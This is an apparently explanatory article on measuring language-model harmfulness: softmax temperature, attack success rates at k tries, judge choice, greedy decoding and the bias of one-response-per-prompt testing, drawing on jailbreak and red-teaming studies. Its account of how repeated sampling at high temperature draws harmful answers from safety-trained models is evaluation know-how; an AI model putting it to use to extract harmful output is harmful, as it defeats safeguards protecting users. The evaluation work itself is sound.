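# One response per prompt: sampling noise and worst-case risk in measuring how harmful a language model's answers are

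## What is being measured when a prompt is scored for harm?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Developers train the models they release to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. Researchers check the result by sending a model a list of such requests and counting the harmful answers. A model in everyday use picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt (the text a user sends) can produce a refusal one time and full instructions the next. Each prompt therefore has a probability of producing harm rather than a fixed pass or fail result, and a test that collects one answer per prompt records only one random outcome.

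### From token scores to a response

Models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / (sum over all tokens j of e^(z_j / T))

T is the temperature, which *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes as scaling the scores before sampling. Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, and dividing by a large T narrows them. Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens for its answer to a harmful request, and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0.

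| First token | Score z | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "Well" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 gives "Sorry" its 66.5%. Raising the temperature shrinks the top token's lead without changing the order of the tokens. "Sure" opens about one answer in 63 at the lowest temperature and nearly one in five at the highest. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran experiments at temperatures up to 2.0. As T shrinks towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The formula divides by T, so T cannot be exactly zero, and "temperature zero" usually means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

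Temperature is one of several decoding settings. A top-k limit keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and a top-p limit keeps the smallest group of top-scoring tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a top-k limit of 2, the model in the example could not begin with "Sure" at any temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9 for two of its three models. That temperature is the default in Ollama, a program for running openly available models.

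After drawing one token, the model appends it to the text, computes new scores and draws again, until it draws a token that ends the answer. Early draws matter a lot, because the scores after "Sure" differ from those after "Sorry". The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If every token in a 200-token answer had a 95% chance, that exact text would still have only about a 1 in 28,500 chance. Most of the alternatives would differ only in wording. The relevant quantity for safety is the total probability of all harmful texts, however they are worded.

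### Red-teaming, the judge and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. With language models, testers send prompts meant to bring out behaviour that the developer has forbidden. A prompt or technique that gets round the model's refusals is called a jailbreak. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise this work in *HarmBench*, which compares 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours.

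A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether each answer is harmful. The crudest judges search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count it as a success for the attacker if they find none. Others are classifiers trained for the purpose, or a second language model with written instructions. Many judges give a yes or no. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded score instead. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, an answer with rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625.

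The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. On one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues counted 144 successes in 150 cases when the judge checked for refusal phrases, and 4 in 150 when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only restated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

Testers usually summarize results with the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that ASR is the fraction of harmful requests for which the attacker got what he wanted, rather than the fraction of attacks that succeeded. The tester separately chooses how many responses the attacker may collect for each request, and the k in ASR@k is that number. ASR@1 allows one response per prompt, and ASR@k counts a prompt if the judge marks at least one of k responses as harmful.

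Papers often don't state k, the number of responses allowed per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 0.89 and a rival scored 0.31. The first method was allowed 392 responses per prompt (eight under each of 49 decoding settings), and the rival was allowed one. Both scores were called attack success rates, but the difference in k means they can't be used to rank the methods.

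### Three quantities for one prompt

If a prompt yields a harmful answer 1 time in 100 at fixed decoding settings, its harm probability, p, is 0.01. Formally, p is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that count as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this quantity query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. It can change with the prompt, the model or the decoding settings.

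Expected harm is the average harm score over all the responses the model might give. It equals p when the judge scores harmful responses 1 and all others 0, but it can differ from p when the judge gives graded scores. For example, if the harmful answers to the invented prompt average 0.75 and all the others score 0, expected harm is 0.0075. Another prompt could have the same expected harm with rarer harmful answers that each score 1, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the two prompts.

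The k-try risk is the chance that at least one of k independent responses is harmful. All k are harmless with probability (1 - p)^k, so the risk is 1 - (1 - p)^k. It rises with the number of tries even though the model stays the same. For the invented prompt, it is 1% for one try, 9.6% for ten, 63.4% for a hundred and 98% for the 392 tries in the comparison above.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is constant. These assumptions roughly hold when a user sends the identical prompt in a new conversation each time, but not when the user rewrites the prompt after every refusal, since each new wording has its own p. If the assumptions hold for each prompt in a test set, the expected ASR@k for the whole set is the average of the prompts' k-try risks.

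### The estimate and the thing estimated

Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a sample of answers and the verdicts on them. Statisticians call the true quantity the estimand, the rule for estimating it from data the estimator, and the resulting number the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with drug trials, where the survival rate among the trial's patients is a fact about those patients but matters mainly as a guide to how other patients would fare. Similarly, a reported ASR is evidence about a probability of success.

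An estimator can go wrong through bias, which is how far its results lie from the truth on average, or through variance, which is how much they scatter from one run to the next. Suppose the tester draws one response to the invented prompt and reports 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. On average, he will report 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1 in the remaining run, so the average report is 0.01, which is exactly p. The single response is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, but every individual report is badly wrong. The variance is p(1 - p) = 0.0099, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.1, ten times p.

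The standard deviation falls slowly, with the square root of the number of responses. A hundred responses bring it down to about 0.01, which is still as large as p, and there is still a 37% chance that all hundred are harmless.

If the estimand is the k-try risk for a hundred tries, the same single response gives a much worse estimate. A plug-in estimate replaces p in the formula with the observed frequency. The estimated risk is then 0 if the observed frequency is 0 and 1 if it is 1, so the average estimate is again 0.01, while the true risk is 0.634. Whether an estimator is biased depends on the estimand, which the question "how harmful is this prompt?" leaves unspecified.

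### Where the chance comes in

A safety test that someone repeats will seldom give the same number twice, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

The measured rate depends partly on the choice of prompts. A test set is a sample from all the requests that might matter, and a different sample would have given a different rate. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in March 2025) gives a typical case in which 75 successes on 150 prompts produce a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate on new prompts of the same kind. Souly and colleagues similarly calculate a worst-case margin of about 0.05 either way, at 90% confidence, for their 313 prompts. These margins don't account for prompts of the wrong kind, and adding more such prompts would make the estimate more precise without making it measure the right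 thing. In one published set of "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten about political activities and found one clear violation of the developer's policy, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule.

Even with the prompts fixed, a harm score can vary because the model samples its response, and temperature controls the randomness of that sampling. The score also depends on a judge, who makes errors. A judge that is itself a language model may not make the same errors each time it scores the same response. Of the 81 label changes that one model showed at temperature zero, Larsen traced at least 9 to the judge alone.

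A tester can separate the effects of the judge, the model's sampling and the choice of prompts by holding some of them fixed. If he submits the same saved answers to the judge again, any change in the score comes from the judge. Generating new answers to the same prompts adds variation from the model's sampling, and using a new set of prompts shows how much the score depended on the original selection. A benchmark that stores one response per prompt, runs the judge once and reports a single percentage combines all three effects in that figure.

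### How one response became the convention

The practice of drawing one response per prompt is older than the large benchmarks. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the model under test uses greedy decoding "to improve evaluation efficiency", and cite three attack papers from 2023 that had done the same. Under greedy decoding, a second response would be a copy of the first, so one is enough. HarmBench also found that changing the number of tokens the model may generate could change the ASR by up to 30%, and standardised the limit at 512.

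StrongREJECT similarly scores a single response to a single prompt, and its margin of error depends only on the number of prompts. The paper doesn't state the temperature or the number of responses per prompt for its main runs. However, an appendix shows three different answers from GPT-4 to the same prompt at temperature zero and notes that the model is still non-deterministic at that setting. Larsen suggests that similar residual variation in his own experiments probably comes from small differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic.

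In 2025, Beyer and colleagues described greedy decoding as the dominant setup in research on the robustness of language models. They object that deployed chatbots sample their answers, so the test doesn't reflect how people use them. They also distinguish attacks that refine one prompt and test it with a single greedy response from attacks that keep querying the model until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out, and they ask researchers to stop comparing the two as if they were equivalent.

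Greedy decoding changes the estimand. Suppose that the greedy answer to the invented prompt is a refusal. The score is then 0 on every run, leftover variation aside. This removes the variance, but as an estimate of p at the settings users meet, the score is too low by 0.01, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. For a prompt whose greedy answer is harmful, the estimate is too high instead. One response sampled at the deployed settings gives a far noisier estimate, but one that is correct on average. The literature tends to call both methods single-shot testing.

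Greedy answers, however, take little compute and are nearly reproducible, and a researcher testing whether a change to a prompt has any effect may prefer to avoid sampling noise. Greedy decoding is still common in 2026. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sets the temperature to zero for seven open models, expressly to eliminate sampling variance. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses temperature zero in its tests of four commercial models, with one response per prompt. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most jailbreak papers neither fix the temperature nor report it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that three standard test sets, JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, prescribe no decoding procedure that would keep refusals stable as the temperature changes.

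Papers about measurement have moved away from the convention. Angell and colleagues criticize existing evaluations for sampling only one output or a few, and drew 10,000 per prompt for their reference figures. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 per prompt. They recommend that safety assessments report how the chance of at least one confirmed failure grows with the number of tries, and keep deterministic decoding as a control. Practice in 2026 therefore looks divided, though these are individual research papers, and developers may test their own models differently before a release.

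### Two different worst cases

People who worry about using a single response per prompt usually say that it misses the worst case, which can mean either the worst response to a prompt or the worst prompt in a set. Angell and colleagues separate the distribution of inputs that bring out harm from the distribution of outputs the model generates for any one input. The worst response is the most harmful answer the model might give to that exact prompt, even if it would rarely give it. The worst prompt is the one with the highest risk, for instance the highest p.

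If a set contains the invented prompt, with its p of 0.01, and another whose p is 0.6, the second is 60 times as likely to produce a harmful answer. But the second prompt's harmful answers may be mild, while the first prompt's rare harmful answer may be the most dangerous in the set. Sampling one response to each will probably reveal that the second prompt can produce harm, but will miss the first prompt's harmful answer 99 times in 100. Sampling ten thousand responses to the first prompt would almost certainly find a harmful answer, but would provide no information about the second.

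A search over prompts can also miss vulnerabilities. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found for two families of attack that even the best single configuration missed vulnerable prompts that other variants of the same attack exposed. This is a failure of coverage, which is how much of the range of relevant prompts a test includes. Sampling more responses per prompt reveals more of the rare answers to prompts already on the list, but finding what the list has left out requires different prompts.

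## How much do a model's answers to one prompt vary?

If every prompt had a harm probability of exactly 0 or 1, one response would be enough to classify it. Sampling only one response becomes a problem when many prompts have probabilities in between. Researchers have checked where prompts fall by sending models the same requests repeatedly, twenty times each in one study and ten thousand times each in another.

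### Twenty responses to each request

Larsen tested four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They were Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. The 876 requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, an older collection of the same kind, and the models received them without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, with a different seed every time. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so a new seed normally means a new draw from the same distribution. Each model therefore gave 20 responses per request, and the four models gave 70,080 in all.

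Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counts a flip when the responses to one request don't all get the same label.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
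| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

For Llama, the share of requests with mixed labels more than quadruples between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1.0. Qwen 3's share starts higher and hardly changes above a temperature of 0.3. But even at the highest temperature, all five of a model's responses had the same label for at least three quarters of the requests.

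A flip rate depends on how many responses the tester draws, just as ASR@k does. Suppose a request gets a refusal 95% of the time and some other label 5% of the time. The probability of seeing both labels is 23% with five responses and 64% with twenty. This is part of the reason the last column of the table is higher than the others, and a hundred seeds would have given higher rates in every column.

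Many of the flips are also mild. A request counts as flipped even if the model refuses 19 times and gives hedged, partial help once. Larsen therefore rescored the data with two labels instead of three. With three labels, the average flip rate over the four models is 24.9%. The rate drops to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. The 11.4% are the cases in which a model complied fully at least once and did something less at least once.

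Larsen also found full compliance at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13.0%). If this figure and the earlier one are based on the same labels, only about 1.6% of the combinations produced full compliance all 20 times. For nearly nine in ten of the combinations with any full compliance, the verdict from one response would then have depended on which response was sampled, though some of the variation in verdicts comes from the judge's inconsistency.

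### Which requests flip

Larsen compares kinds of request using a Safety Stability Index, the share of a request's 20 responses that carry its most common label. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of the requests are unstable, depending on the model.

The instability is concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found 112 about copyright, with a mean index of 0.568. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to training that is clear about self-harm but not about whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm, which seems plausible. The concentration in copyright requests affects how alarming the overall flip rates are, since a model that sometimes recites a passage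 from a book is a different problem from one that sometimes explains how to build a weapon.

The category figures need some caution, however. They imply about 132 unstable requests (100 on copyright, 26 on hacking and 6 on misinformation), but the highest total Larsen gives for any model is 125. Some requests may have been counted twice because they matched the keywords for two categories. Larsen also doesn't state which model or judge the breakdown uses.

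Copyright requests can't account for all of the variation. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on about 239 requests. Even if those included all 112 copyright requests, about 127 flips would remain, or one in six of the other requests. The same calculation for Gemma leaves 49 flips, or about 6% of the other requests.

Larsen also reports that, within each model, requests that get more compliance have a lower index, and concludes that models' answers vary more on borderline requests. Much of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. A request that the model always refuses has an index of 1. Replacing some refusals with compliance lowers the index until compliance becomes the most common label, which doesn't happen for most requests. The correlation would therefore appear even if no request were borderline in any other sense.

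### When the majority label counts as the truth

To estimate how many responses a tester needs, Larsen runs a simulation on the Llama 3.1 8B data, this time with labels from a larger Llama model. The "ground truth" for each request is the most common label among its 20 responses. The simulation draws some of those 20 responses at random and checks whether their most common label matches the ground truth. It matches for 92.5% of requests with one response, 95.1% with three, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Larsen infers that a test with one response per request misclassifies about 7.5% of requests, and recommends using at least three.

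The reference label in this analysis comes from only 20 responses. The full set of 20 matches it by construction, and smaller draws reuse some of the same responses, so the agreement rates are probably somewhat too high. The pool also mixes four temperatures, so its share of harmful responses doesn't estimate p at any setting a user would meet. Larsen repeats the analysis at fixed temperatures, with the most common of five labels as the reference label. A single response matches it for 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0.

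Using a majority label at all is the more serious problem for a safety test. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. The majority label is "refuse", although half of the responses gave the user at least a partial answer.

Majority voting hides rare harm entirely. If a request has 19 refusals and one harmful response, its true label is "refuse", so a tester who draws one response matches that label 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the tester sees the harmful response, and the analysis counts this as a mistake. If the tester draws three of the 20 responses instead, at most one can be harmful, so the majority is always "refuse" and agreement rises to 100%. The test is then perfectly reliable by Larsen's measure, but its result never shows the harm. The recommendation of three responses therefore suits a tester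 who wants to know what a model usually does. Estimating expected harm requires the fraction of harmful responses instead of a vote, and estimating the k-try risk requires knowing whether any response was harmful.

Twenty responses are also too few to find rare harm reliably. A request with a p of 0.01 produces no harmful response in 20 tries 82% of the time. Among the 454 combinations with at least one full compliance, Larsen calculates that an attacker would typically need only two tries to get full compliance. That estimate excludes requests on which compliance was too rare to appear in 20 responses.

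### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer responses. They sent the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, again without jailbreaks, to five models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 more at a temperature of 1.0. StrongREJECT's judge, a small model trained for the task, scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A response counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

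| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to roughly 230 of the requests. For Olmo 3, the corresponding counts were one and 56.

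The right-hand column is ASR@10,000, so it includes requests with a p of around 0.0001, and a judge that wrongly flags a tiny share of refusals would add more. The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% reflects both the change from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1.0 and the increase from one response to 10,000. Repetition clearly accounts for a large part of the jump, because when Angell and colleagues drew more responses at the same temperature, the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising for all five models.

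Sampling more responses per request can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie under greedy decoding. According to Angell and colleagues, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen with few samples, but the order changes after 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama is ten percentage points worse.

Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Model A has a p of 0.1 on 40 requests out of 100 and never gives a harmful answer to the rest. Model B has a p of only 0.001, but on 80 requests. ASR@1 is 4% for A and 0.08% for B, so B looks fifty times safer. With 1,000 tries per request, however, A fails on all 40 of its vulnerable requests, while B fails on about 51. Both rankings are valid, because a user who asks once runs a greater risk with A, while a persistent attacker with a long list of requests gets harmful answers to more of them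 from B.

### How a flat average can hide a change in risk

Chouldechova and colleagues varied the decoding settings more systematically. They had criticised Huang and colleagues for comparing 392 responses per prompt with one, and they reran that study's experiment to find out why its success rates were high. Some decoding settings might make a model more likely to comply, or any setting with enough randomness might produce a success if the tester keeps sampling responses.

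To separate the two, they took the original 100 prompts and 49 decoding settings (various temperatures, top-k limits and top-p limits) and drew 49 responses for every prompt under every setting, about 240,000 per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0. They could then compute both ASR@1 and ASR@49 for each setting.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, ASR@1 stayed near 0.2 under almost all sampling settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose with the temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits. A tester who compared the settings using only ASR@1 would have concluded that the settings hardly matter.

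The two results fit together once one looks at single prompts. At low temperatures, most prompts had a success probability close to 0 or close to 1. As the temperature rose, many of the more successful prompts became less so, while prompts that had effectively never succeeded acquired a small chance of success. The losses and gains roughly cancelled in the average. An invented set of 100 prompts reproduces the pattern:

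| Temperature | p for 20 prompts | p for the other 80 | ASR@1 | ASR@49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| High | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, p is 0.16 lower for each of the 20 vulnerable prompts and 0.04 higher for each of the other 80. Each group's total changes by 3.2 expected successes, and the two changes cancel, so ASR@1 stays the same. With 49 tries, the decrease makes no difference, because a prompt with a p of 0.84 is still practically certain to succeed at least once. But a prompt with a p of 0.04 has only about a 14% chance (0.96^49) of never succeeding, so around 69 of the 80 formerly safe prompts now succeed at least once.

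Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as rising entropy, meaning that the success probabilities take on a wider variety of values, though in this example the prompts have become more alike. For a given average, repeated tries find the fewest vulnerable prompts when a few prompts always produce harmful answers and the rest never do, and the most when every prompt is equally likely to produce one.

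For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings also made compliance more likely in that model. Repetition still had a very large effect. On a separate set of 160 prompts, sending each unaltered request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 gave a success rate of 0.83 on the 7B model. In the benchmark study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 0.88 on that model, with a similar number of tries but a different judge.

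The same mechanism might explain an odd result in Larsen's data. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0, even though three of the four models flipped most often at that temperature. Larsen suggests that sampling at a high temperature may produce incoherent text that doesn't engage with the request. Another possible explanation is that the models refused some requests they would obey under greedy decoding and obeyed a few they would refuse. That would also lower average compliance and produce more mixed labels. Larsen tests neither explanation. Either way, a lower average at a high temperature is no evidence that a model is safer against repeated tries.

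### Greedy decoding follows one path

Greedy decoding removes this variety, even when the top token's lead is narrow. Suppose a model opens its answer to a request with "Sorry" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49% of the time, and that the opening determines whether it helps. If a small change in training swapped the percentages, the greedy score would jump from 0 to 1, although p would only rise from 0.49 to 0.51.

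The greedy answer isn't necessarily the most probable answer either. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, an extended argument against deterministic use of language models, sampled up to 32 chains of reasoning for each of a set of arithmetic and commonsense questions. The greedy chain was often less probable than another chain that sampling brought up. This can happen because a popular first token may lead to many different continuations that divide its probability among them, while a slightly less popular one leads to a single continuation that keeps all of it. Greedy decoding makes the locally best choice at each step and never compares complete answers. (The paper's own section on safety overlooks this and defines the greedy answer as the most probable complete one.)

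Text from greedy decoding also varies between runs, sometimes a great deal. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues also saw answers vary when they set the top-k limit to 1, which leaves the model one token to choose from. One pair of answers differed in a single phrase and then continued in almost the same words.

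The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split the sums inside a language model into many parts and combine them in an order that can vary. The resulting differences in the token scores are tiny and usually don't affect which token is chosen. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest, and every later token then follows from a different text.

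On commercial services, answers can also vary with the number of other users, because a server processes several people's prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. According to Joshi and colleagues, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in a 2025 post that this is the main reason most such services give varying answers at temperature zero. The company wrote routines that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and got identical outputs on repeated runs, though such routines are slower than the usual ones. Joshi and colleagues add that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" answers to identical requests, and that providers sometimes change the model behind a name without notice.

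The variation that remains at temperature zero affects safety scores less than the differences in text suggest. Qwen 2.5's greedy text varied for more than 80% of requests, but the label varied for only 9.2%, and the judge caused some of that variation. More importantly, repeated runs at temperature zero are a poor substitute for sampling. They reveal near-ties between tokens along the greedy path, but a harmful opening with a probability of 1% is far from a tie and will almost never appear.

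Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output as a bug to fix, while Joshi and colleagues regard variation as essential to what a language model is. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a safety test benefits from both controlled arithmetic and random sampling. A server with fixed-order arithmetic can still sample at a temperature of 1.0 from a recorded seed, and another tester with the same software and hardware could then reproduce all 10,000 responses exactly.

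### Does the gap grow with capability?

Joshi and colleagues also claim that tests using greedy decoding become more misleading as models become more capable, so that the strongest models look safest while having "fatter harmful tails". If true, this would be the most important finding in the area, because the standard test would be least reliable for the models where errors matter most. Their evidence comes from comparing greedy decoding with eight sampled responses per prompt on collections of jailbreak prompts.

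| Model | Greedy ASR | ASR@8 | Difference | Share of ASR@8 that greedy decoding misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 89% |

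The last column, which the paper calls the deterministic illusion index, rises steeply. Over the last five models, it rises because it divides the difference between the two rates, which is almost constant at 0.25 to 0.27, by ASR@8, which keeps shrinking. ASR@8 falls from 0.75 to 0.28 down the table, so the models that look safest under greedy decoding are also the safest under sampling. The index approaches 100%, its worst possible value, for any model whose greedy score approaches zero. For example, a model with a greedy score of 0 and an ASR@8 of 0.001 would get 100%.

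It is also doubtful that capability explains the difference between these models. The list runs from older models with little safety training to newer ones with more, and Joshi and colleagues describe the first group as weaker or poorly aligned. When they compare models of the same family, the larger model has fewer dangerous prompts. In Llama 3, the share of prompts that become almost certain to fail after 8 or 16 tries falls from 15–20% at 8 billion parameters to 10–15% at 70 billion, though the prompts that remain in this tail are just as dangerous.

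The numbers are also open to doubt. The table's caption refers to "our simulations", while the surrounding text describes an experiment on real models, so it is hard to tell which figures are measurements. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1 Distill inconsistently: in one place the model has broad regions of high risk under both kinds of decoding, and in another its risk under greedy decoding is almost zero for at least three quarters of the prompts.

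The results from Angell and colleagues, which come from far more responses, don't support the claim either. The gap between the greedy score and the rate after 10,000 samples was widest for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of their five models, at 83 percentage points. For Phi-4, the largest, it was 26. Five models with different training can't establish the opposite trend, but they show that the gap doesn't always grow with size. Both data sets do support a more modest version of the claim, that a greedy score near zero is weak evidence about how a model behaves under repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 both had greedy scores below 2%, but their rates after 10,000 samples differed by a factor of four.

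None of these four studies sampled a frontier model of 2026. Larsen's models have at most 12 billion parameters, Chouldechova and colleagues used models from 2023, and the largest in *Stochastic CHAOS* is Mixtral 8×22B, from 2024. These studies therefore don't show how much current commercial models' answers vary. Larsen warns that larger and closed models may be more or less stable than the small ones. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because they lacked the computing power.

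## Why does one response misstate worst-case risk?

One response, scored 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 - p). No other way of scoring the response is unbiased for every p. If a tester reports a after a harmless answer and b after a harmful one, the average report is a(1 - p) + bp. This equals a when p = 0, so a must be 0, and it equals b when p = 1, so b must be 1. Lecture notes for *STAT 801*, a mathematical statistics course at Simon Fraser University, prove the same for larger samples. If c of n responses are harmful, the observed frequency c/n is the only function of c whose mean is p for every possible p.

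The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge what would happen if a user tried more than once.

### The shortfall over k tries

As an estimate of the k-try risk, the single score has this bias:

p - [1 - (1 - p)^k] = -(1 - p) × [1 - (1 - p)^(k-1)]

Both factors on the right lie between 0 and 1, so the minus sign in front makes the bias zero or negative. It is zero only if k is 1, or if p is 0 or 1. This also follows without algebra, because the k tries include the first one, so the chance that at least one of them is harmful can't be smaller than the chance that the first one is.

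For the invented prompt with p = 0.01, the bias at 100 tries is -0.624. On average, 99 out of 100 single-response tests report 0. A tester who uses that result to judge the risk from persistent users will call the prompt safe, even though a user who sends it 100 times will probably get a harmful answer.

| p | Average single score | 100-try risk | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | -0.010 |
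| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | -0.094 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.634 | -0.624 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.994 | -0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | -0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.000 | -0.010 |

With 100 tries, the shortfall is greatest near p = 0.045, for a prompt that the model refuses about 21 times in 22. It is small at both ends of the table. At p = 0.99, a single response nearly always shows that the prompt is dangerous. At p = 0.0001, the prompt remains fairly safe even after 100 tries, though the single-response score is too low by a factor of almost 100, because the k-try risk of a rare event is close to k times p.

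A score from one response is fine if it is labelled ASR@1, because that label refers to only one try, not 100. But published labels are rarely that clear. Chouldechova and colleagues list six different quantities that papers report as attack success rates. Even the more specific term "Top-1" has at least two meanings. In one paper it refers to requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded, and in another to the success rate of the single best attack template across all requests.

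### Putting a frequency into the formula

If c of n sampled responses are harmful, the plug-in estimate of the k-try risk is 1 - (1 - c/n)^k. This estimate is too low on average, even though c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, the probability that a single response is harmful.

The estimated k-try risk is too low on average because the true risk rises steeply with p at first and then flattens out. Overestimating p therefore adds less to the estimate than underestimating p by the same amount takes away. Suppose the observed frequency were equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, which averages to the correct 0.01. The estimated 100-try risks would be 0 and 0.867, which average 0.434, well below the true 0.634. A curve that flattens in this way is called concave, and Jensen's inequality is the general rule that the average of a concave function is never greater than the function of the average.

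For two tries, the bias is exactly -p(1 - p)/n, the negative of the variance of the observed frequency. Calculating the risk from the observed frequency turns random error in the frequency into a systematic error in the risk, which only a larger sample reduces.

The bias can be very large for larger k. With ten responses to the invented prompt, there is a 90.4% chance that none is harmful, which makes the estimated 100-try risk 0. If even one is harmful, the observed frequency is at least 0.1 and the estimate is practically 1. The estimate therefore averages about 0.096, almost equal to the chance that at least one of the ten responses is harmful.

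| Responses drawn, n | Average plug-in estimate of the 100-try risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.471 |
| 500 | 0.598 |
| 1,000 | 0.616 |
| True value | 0.634 |

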